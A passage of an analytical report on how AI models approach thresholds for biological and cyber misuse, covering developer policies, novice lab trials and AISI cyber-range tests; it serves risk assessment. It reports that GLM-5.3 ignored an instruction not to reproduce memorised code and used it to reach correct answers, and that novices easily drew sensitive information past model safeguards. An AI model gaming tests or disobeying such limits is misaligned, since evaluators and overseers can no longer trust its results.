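If Montague is right, AI alone won't produce the jump for new agents. But improvements made under a cap can make a later jump larger. In the example above, the nine reliable steps add little while the tenth stays at 5%. If some other advance then raises the tenth to 50%, end-to-end success goes from 4.6% to 46%. With the other steps at 80%, the same advance would have raised it only from 0.7% to 6.7%. A government that relies on one remaining barrier needs to watch it closely, even if every new AI model seems to make little difference.

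Attackers also vary in skill, so they cross the threshold at different times. Suppose a hundred people would carry out an attack if they could. If one AI model made all of them capable at once, the danger would jump. If their skills varied enough to spread the crossings over five years, about twenty would become capable each year. In the earlier model of a single catastrophe, this means the attack rate λ starts low and climbs.

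How gradual this is depends on how fast AI improves. If models go from helping experts to helping novices in one year instead of five, all hundred people cross within that year. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives rough guesses of when a series of imagined future models could provide such help. The model dated January 2026 is more than good enough to help experts with research on new biological weapons but can't make novices capable of it. The one dated March 2027 probably can. These are one person's judgements about fictional models, but they illustrate how AI might cover a wide range of users' skill levels in fourteen months.

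Partial help also has some value to an attacker. Kremer notes that clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price. If each mistake halves the value of the result instead of destroying it, ten steps at 80% reliability yield 35% of the full value on average, compared with 11% if any mistake destroys it. At 99% reliability, the figures are 95% and 90%. The difference is larger at low reliability, so harm starts earlier and rises less steeply. This pattern fits fraud, where a clumsy attempt may still bring in some money, better than a weapon that either works or doesn't.

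AI can also add to the risk of a catastrophe without making everyone capable of causing one. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has a method for estimating attack risk that combines capability test results with historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, AI raises the share of science graduates who could do difficult pathogen work by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. Most graduates might still fail, but more people would be able to succeed.

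### A threshold nobody can locate

Even if harm jumps at a threshold, nobody knows in advance how capable a model has to be to reach it. The barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. Because the threshold is uncertain, expected harm rises smoothly with capability even if actual harm would jump.

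Let F(c) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below capability c. If harm jumps to H at the threshold and there are no defences, the expected yearly harm from outsiders with capability c is

H × F(c).

Suppose H is 100 and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten years of progress. Expected harm then rises by 10 a year, as it does on the smooth path in the previous section. The two cases still match when defences are included. If defences take two years and outsiders are half a year behind, expected harm is 15 a year in both cases, once outsiders and defenders have both begun to work through the range.

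A planner who had to set a lag today and could never revise it would have no reason to treat smooth harm and a hidden threshold differently, at least if only the average mattered. But people would experience them very differently, because outsiders do 15 units of damage every year when harm is smooth, while with a hidden threshold they do none for perhaps several years and then 150 in eighteen months.

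A hidden threshold also gives testers a specific point to look for, which they can use to estimate when the danger will begin. They can't do this if harm rises smoothly with capability. A frontier model crosses the threshold before outsiders have the capability, so if outsiders are a year behind, the developer and the government have about a year before the danger begins.

They can also learn from models that don't cross the threshold. In the example, the chance of a crossing in the first year is 10%. If six years pass without one, the threshold must lie in the remaining four, and the chance for the next year rises to 25%. Each model that doesn't cross is therefore a reason to prepare harder for the next one.

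All of this depends on tests that can detect when a model crosses a threshold. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that people may discover that an open-weight model has passed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. In that case, defenders would have had no warning before the misuse began.

### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over whether language models themselves gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They found that on arithmetic and several other kinds of problems, models did little better than chance up to a certain size, beyond which scores rose sharply. On this evidence, a developer might train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous ability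 nobody had predicted.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. Researchers often marked an answer correct only if every part was right. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for a ten-step task. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved steadily with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict metric.

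Later work still found some jumps. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with metrics that give partial credit. In October 2024, however, Anthropic noted in its record of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that capability was improving "more smoothly with scale", though it added that precise forecasts might become necessary later.

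For misuse, a jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still be real, because an attacker who needs every step to work gets no partial credit either. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is useful because it suggests that finer measurements may reveal the jump before it arrives. Testers who track each step could see reliability climbing from 70% to 80% and estimate when the whole chain will start to work.

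Such an estimate would be rough, because small measurement errors compound across steps. If testers can't tell whether each step of a twenty-step task is 90% or 95% reliable, they can't tell whether the chance of completing the task is 12% or 36%. They may also have left out the step that is the bottleneck.

### The lines that developers draw

AI companies have had to set thresholds despite this uncertainty. They publish policies that specify safeguards for different levels of capability. With each new model they also release a *system card*, a safety document that reports which levels the model has reached.

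The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them.

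The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team do the work from end to end without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which it would have to do if it had no AI or only the models of 2023.

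The definitions reflect different ideas about harm. CB-1 requires significant help, which can grow by degrees, while CB-2 requires end-to-end success, so a model that is excellent at most of the work and poor at the rest doesn't qualify. The definitions also concern different attackers. Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, who complain that AI companies worry too much about the lone terrorist with a virus and too little about states and organised groups. CB-2 partly addresses that complaint because it concerns a team with real resources.

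At CB-1, Anthropic filters what users ask and what the model answers, but exempts trusted users from some filters. It also pays people to find ways around the filters and guards the model's weights. At CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends that the industry go further at CB-2, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but says it can't promise to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

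In the June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only after vetting.

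OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines a capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also requires them during development for a Critical one.

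In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in that field. The classification changed the safeguards around the model and how many people could use its full hacking abilities. It did not measure a sudden rise in the harm attackers were doing.

### How a developer decides

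When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it said that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models now do well on most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those results don't establish that the risk is high either, but Anthropic has applied the safeguards anyway. The date it does so marks when its evidence stopped being reassuring, which may be well before a novice could complete an attack.

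Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In March 2025, it decided to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because they "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the policy's list of changes. In May 2026, it reworded CB-2 to be about replacing world-leading specialists from end to end, rather than helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a leading specialist. Anthropic made the change weeks before it judged that Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, had not reached CB-2.

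MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the evidence behind the September verdict. Most of it comes from exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. The reviewers know of no new automated test for CB-2 since the one in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in May. Human exercises may be the best way to study expertise that is hard to score, but their results depend on who takes part and how well they use the model, and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

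Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights, so one company may freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* nevertheless describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but requiring each company to have thresholds is much weaker than holding them all to the same one.

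A cautious declaration that a model has crossed a threshold can be useful even if it comes too early. If a company makes it six months before the actual crossing and defenders respond at once, they gain six months to prepare, but legitimate users face restrictions for six months longer. If the company waits for firm evidence, defenders may start too late. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence on biology but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the work was complete.

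## Trials of AI help for novices in biology

Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has run the most direct test so far of whether AI lets beginners complete laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 it recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so they resembled the users Anthropic has in mind for CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial and its results.

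The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked independently on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants could try again as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

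The trial's *primary endpoint*, the result researchers chose in advance to judge it by, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant either. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 69% succeeding in the AI group and 55% in the other group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also mastered this task about six days sooner.

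After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have helped a lot or hindered moderately, though under their model the probability that it helped at all is about 85%. They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI.

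### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so there were few successes to compare in either group.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial detects a real effect. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had 36% power if AI doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, which would have raised completion to about 12%. It had 73% power if AI tripled the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

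A trial this size would almost certainly have detected a larger jump, such as AI enabling a third of the novices to finish. That would be a fivefold uplift, which respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models had not carried novices like these over a sharp threshold on these tasks, but it is little evidence about whether the models were getting close to one. By a standard rough calculation, researchers would need around 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the share who finish. They could also recruit people with more training, so that more than a handful finish.

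Completing every task in the primary endpoint would not have amounted to end-to-end success, because participants did the tasks separately and didn't carry their own product from one to the next. The sequence was also easier than a real project because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. It was harder in other ways, since participants had only the scheduled sessions and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas an attacker might have years to work and a knowledgeable friend.

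### From one task to the whole sequence

Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the estimate for a typical task would give a much higher figure. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, it would make success at all three almost three times as likely.

The multiplication fails partly because success at one task is not independent of success at another. If the same careful people tend to pass every task, helping a few more people pass one task adds few who pass all three. Another reason is that the clearest gain was in cell culture, which most participants could already do. Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group completed the DNA assembly, so even if everyone in the group had succeeded at cell culture, its score on the primary endpoint could not have exceeded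 16%.

The chain-of-steps argument predicts this bottleneck, which explains how AI could help with single tasks without visibly raising the completion rate for the whole sequence.

Whether the bottleneck will last depends on its cause. Many biologists stress *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by doing a procedure and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits this explanation. But a later analysis of the trial's records points to another cause.

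Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from RAND, an American research institute, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. They found that only 29 people had a plan for the DNA assembly that could have worked. The problem had looked like a lack of hands-on skill, because in the original analysis 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those.

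Therefore, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, or 41%, compared with the 21% that the original figures implied. Mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice on a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the assembly instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Even then, two-thirds of the group would not have finished. Better advice could raise the completion rate considerably from one generation of models to the next, but a lack of tacit knowledge would limit the increase unless AI helped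 with that too.

### Tests of what models know

Before the trial, concern about novices rested heavily on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio designed to measure skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts who answered portions of it averaged 22%. The experts answered questions within their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the strongest model in the original study scored 43.8%. By spring 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%.

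Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. But the scoring may exaggerate how sudden such a gain is, because the model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement in a list. Scoring had the same effect in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined.

The VCT can't identify a threshold for harm because it leaves out explicitly hazardous material and all physical work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent model, says the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Now that models outscore the experts, a higher score adds little information about what a novice could do.

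A human trial can at least show whether novices manage to extract that knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, each worked in only one of these conditions, usually on a single task.

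With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. AI clearly improved accuracy, but the 4.16 figure is hard to interpret as a simple average because the paper also gives roughly fourfold as the largest gain on any single test. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

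The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 28%, well below the leading models, though some of those models came out after the study. Novices who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may discard the good one. As users gain practice, AI could help them more even if nobody releases a better model.

Zhang and colleagues' participants used many of the same 2025 models as those in the laboratory trial, so newer AI can't explain why one study found a large effect and the other a small one. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, since answering a question accurately is different from succeeding at a physical task. They conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital work. Zhang and colleagues' study could detect a sudden gain in novices' ability to solve problems on paper, but not whether that gain carries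 over to laboratory work.

### Written plans and protocols

Other researchers have asked people to write a plan for an attack, or a protocol for part of the work, and had experts grade it. This is closer to a complete task than a quiz is, and it is safer and cheaper than laboratory work.

An influential early trial was RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams played attackers and planned an operation, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in their viability. RAND's summary concludes that the models then available did not measurably change the risk of an attack. In the same period, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. Chan and colleagues describe the gain in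 accuracy over the internet as mild at most and not significant.

Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cautioned against treating either study as conclusive. He noted that RAND had recruited 15 groups of three people. With so few groups, only a large difference would stand out from the ordinary variation between them. The studies are now useful mainly as a starting point, since they suggest that models in 2023 and early 2024 had no large effect on planning.

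Developers' own trials have been small too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one such trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, though it evidently left out OpenAI's older study. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

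In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training, not with novices. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Six people used only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. In an earlier trial of Opus 4.5, ten people had the model and eleven did not.

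The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group, but its protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures. The best protocol had two. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

Counting failures lets the company see progress that it would miss if it recorded only "works" or "doesn't work". The last column below is an illustration based on the assumption that the 18 failures are equally likely and independent.

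| Protocols written with | Average critical failures | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| A model at Anthropic's mark | 1.8 | 15% |
| A model with half as many failures again | 0.9 | 40% |

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview removed more than two failures but hardly changed the chance of a flawless protocol. Removing another two and a half would raise that chance by about 14 percentage points. A developer who tracks the average number of failures can therefore predict when a threshold in planning is near, though only very roughly with groups this small. Opus 4.6 scored worse than its predecessor, perhaps because the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, or because ten people are too few for a reliable comparison.

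A flawless protocol still has to be carried out, which Anthropic says remains difficult even for experts. In a companion exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas specialists could consistently write largely feasible ones. This suggests that the model added less than expertise did, which fits Anthropic's judgement that the model had not reached CB-2.

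Anthropic's later exercises track expert teams. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the company's November 2026 system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Feasibility scores stayed low, with no report above 3 out of 10, so the model was saving experts time without giving them a workable result. The time estimates rely on graders' judgement, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group working without the model. Mowshowitz expects that some model will eventually bring a step change and doubts that these exercises will catch it in advance.

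### What the trials support about smooth or sudden uplift

Trials up to mid-2025 suggest that AI help has gradually improved novices' knowledge and their performance on the smaller steps of laboratory work, but they show no detectable improvement in completing a whole sequence of steps. We would expect this pattern before a jump in novices' ability to complete the sequence, but also if a step that AI can't improve were going to hold them back for many years. A single trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures success at only one date and the dispute is about how success changes over time.

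The reanalysis of the transcripts makes a rise seem somewhat more likely, because bad advice was part of what held novices back and newer models give it less often. Another laboratory trial is needed to show whether novices can act on the better advice, but no published randomised trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. The developers' 2026 exercises can't answer the question because they involve trained biologists working on paper.

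A repeat could show more of the curve by comparing several generations of models at once. Researchers could assign some novices to the internet alone, some to a 2025 model and some to a 2026 model, then record how far each person gets and whether they finish. This looks practical. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, someone who helped run the Active Site trial puts the cost at $1.9 million and says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Finding skilled staff is harder, as the first trial took four people more than a year.

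The same author proposes a new trial about every six months, partly because developers released four frontier models while the first one was under way. The Active Site trial ran for two months, and its results appeared six months later. On that timetable, even with a trial every six months, a model released just after one trial began would not be tested until the next, and the public would learn the result about fourteen months after the model's release. Researchers could tell developers and governments sooner. The proposal also assumes that a developer can still tighten its safeguards once it has the results, as it can with a model on its own servers. The METR post acknowledges that this assumption fails for irreversible releases, which include any model whose weights are already public.

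## Tests of AI models in simulated cyberattacks

The biology trials took months because people had to do the work by hand. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so testers can have an AI model attempt a complete attack on a simulated network, then repeat the test with the next model. These tests measure what a model can do alone, so they don't show how much it would help a novice. But they track success at the whole task from one model to the next, which nobody has yet done in a laboratory trial.

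The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests a single skill, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

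### An attack in 32 steps

To test the whole sequence, AISI built "The Last Ones", a *cyber range*, or simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a small company with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million *tokens*, the pieces of words that models read and write.

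AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs it finishes. The average shows progress long before any model can finish a run. But an attacker who gets stuck at step 31 fails to steal the data, so the number of finished runs is a better guide to harm.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same range. The table combines their results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) with AISI's earlier ones. The last column can be calculated from the other two because a finished run always counts as 32 steps.

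| Model | Average steps | Finished runs | Average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |

These models' failed runs ended at roughly the same point in the attack. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, and about four of those six came from the three runs it finished. This suggests that a few steps near the middle are especially hard, and that a model that gets past them can often reach the end. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about a fifth of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none, although with only ten runs that could easily be chance.

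AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that step counts don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or lose track of a long plan. The reason matters for how long the barrier will last, because any general improvement at long tasks, such as programming, would also help with planning.

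AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten. With so few runs, the rise from three to six could be chance. But the new version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three runs out of ten. A developer can therefore cross a threshold by updating a model that testers have already assessed. By July, four publicly available closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten, and the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

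TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that Kimi K3's single success shows it could finish the attack under test conditions, but not how reliably it could attack real companies. How much reliability an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who could keep trying would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000.

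The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize models for setting off alarms, but on a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the victim. That risk matters most to an attacker who wants one particular target. A criminal who will take any victim can try each network once and move on, and would succeed on about 10% of networks as weak as the simulated one.

### Partial and full exploits

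The two institutes also gave Kimi K3 a test from Carnegie Mellon University that *ExploitBench* (2026) describes as a "capability ladder". The test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and gets credit for each of 16 capabilities it achieves along the way. A full exploit achieves the highest capability, letting the attacker run any code on the target.

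The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores:

| Model | Average score | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3's average score is more than two-fifths of the leaders', but it wrote no full exploits, while they wrote them for about half of the tasks. Very different results can produce the same average. If a full exploit earns full marks, a model that wrote 13 of them and made no progress on the other 28 flaws would score 32%, the same as Kimi K3, but would be far more useful to an attacker.

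The average is also a poor predictor of when models will begin to achieve full exploits. Kimi K3's average was eight points higher than GLM-5.2's, but neither model achieved a full exploit. UK AISI / CAISI also counted the tasks in which a model reached each milestone on the ladder, and these counts are better predictors. If a model starts to reach the milestones just below the top, full exploits are probably close. Anthropic's count of critical failures in laboratory protocols serves the same purpose in biology.

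A model that scores zero on 41 tasks may still be able to write some exploits. If it could write a full exploit for one flaw in twenty, it would still score zero about 12% of the time. The test also covers only part of an attack, since the model starts from a known flaw and doesn't have to find one.

Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack but couldn't write a full browser exploit. AISI had planted a usable route through the network, The Last Ones, whereas the browser exploit targeted V8, commercial software that Google works hard to protect. The skill needed to complete an attack therefore depends on the target, and a model that can attack a weak network from start to finish may still be far from able to exploit a widely used browser.

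### Right answers from memory

A correct result can also overstate what a model can do. In October 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, evaluated the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that drew on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's scenarios from end to end, although Irregular may have set up the two evaluations differently.

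Irregular also planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. This sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. In another test, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce remembered code, but the model still reproduced it and used it to reach correct answers.

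The 80% figure concerns the search for planted flaws, so it doesn't discredit the three completed attacks. It does cast doubt on scores from tests that use public code. A model that has memorized the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. For a flaw that nobody has discovered, there is no clean version to memorize, so the same model may do much worse against real software. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, and Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too. ExploitBench may have a similar weakness, because its flaws are public and newer models could have been trained on descriptions of them. Memorization is less of a concern for ranges, since testers build the networks themselves.

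### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of shorter tests, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Task length would grow almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with almost threefold at the older one. Leaving out any one model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

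Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and succeeded on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out only about six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed-up because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time.

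AISI says it's unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one. Its test can't settle this because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges, to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. The figures therefore probably understate what the same models could do for an attacker who used more tokens.

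### A harder network

AISI's early ranges were easy targets, so it spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network has stronger security controls, including software that automatically protects individual machines, and no planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

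GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs it completed and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took five hours, which is the figure that appeared in headlines. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

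This is the sharpest jump in any of these tests, and luck can't explain it. But without a planted route, there are no fixed steps to count, so it's harder to tell how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. It may have been one obstacle away, in which case the all-or-nothing result exaggerates the jump in skill.

A mistake in the setup also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have some access, but not whether they could get in from outside. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

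Nobody was monitoring the network during the runs. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The simulated company was small and had no cloud services or real users, although Haigh noted that many real networks may be less secure than its network.

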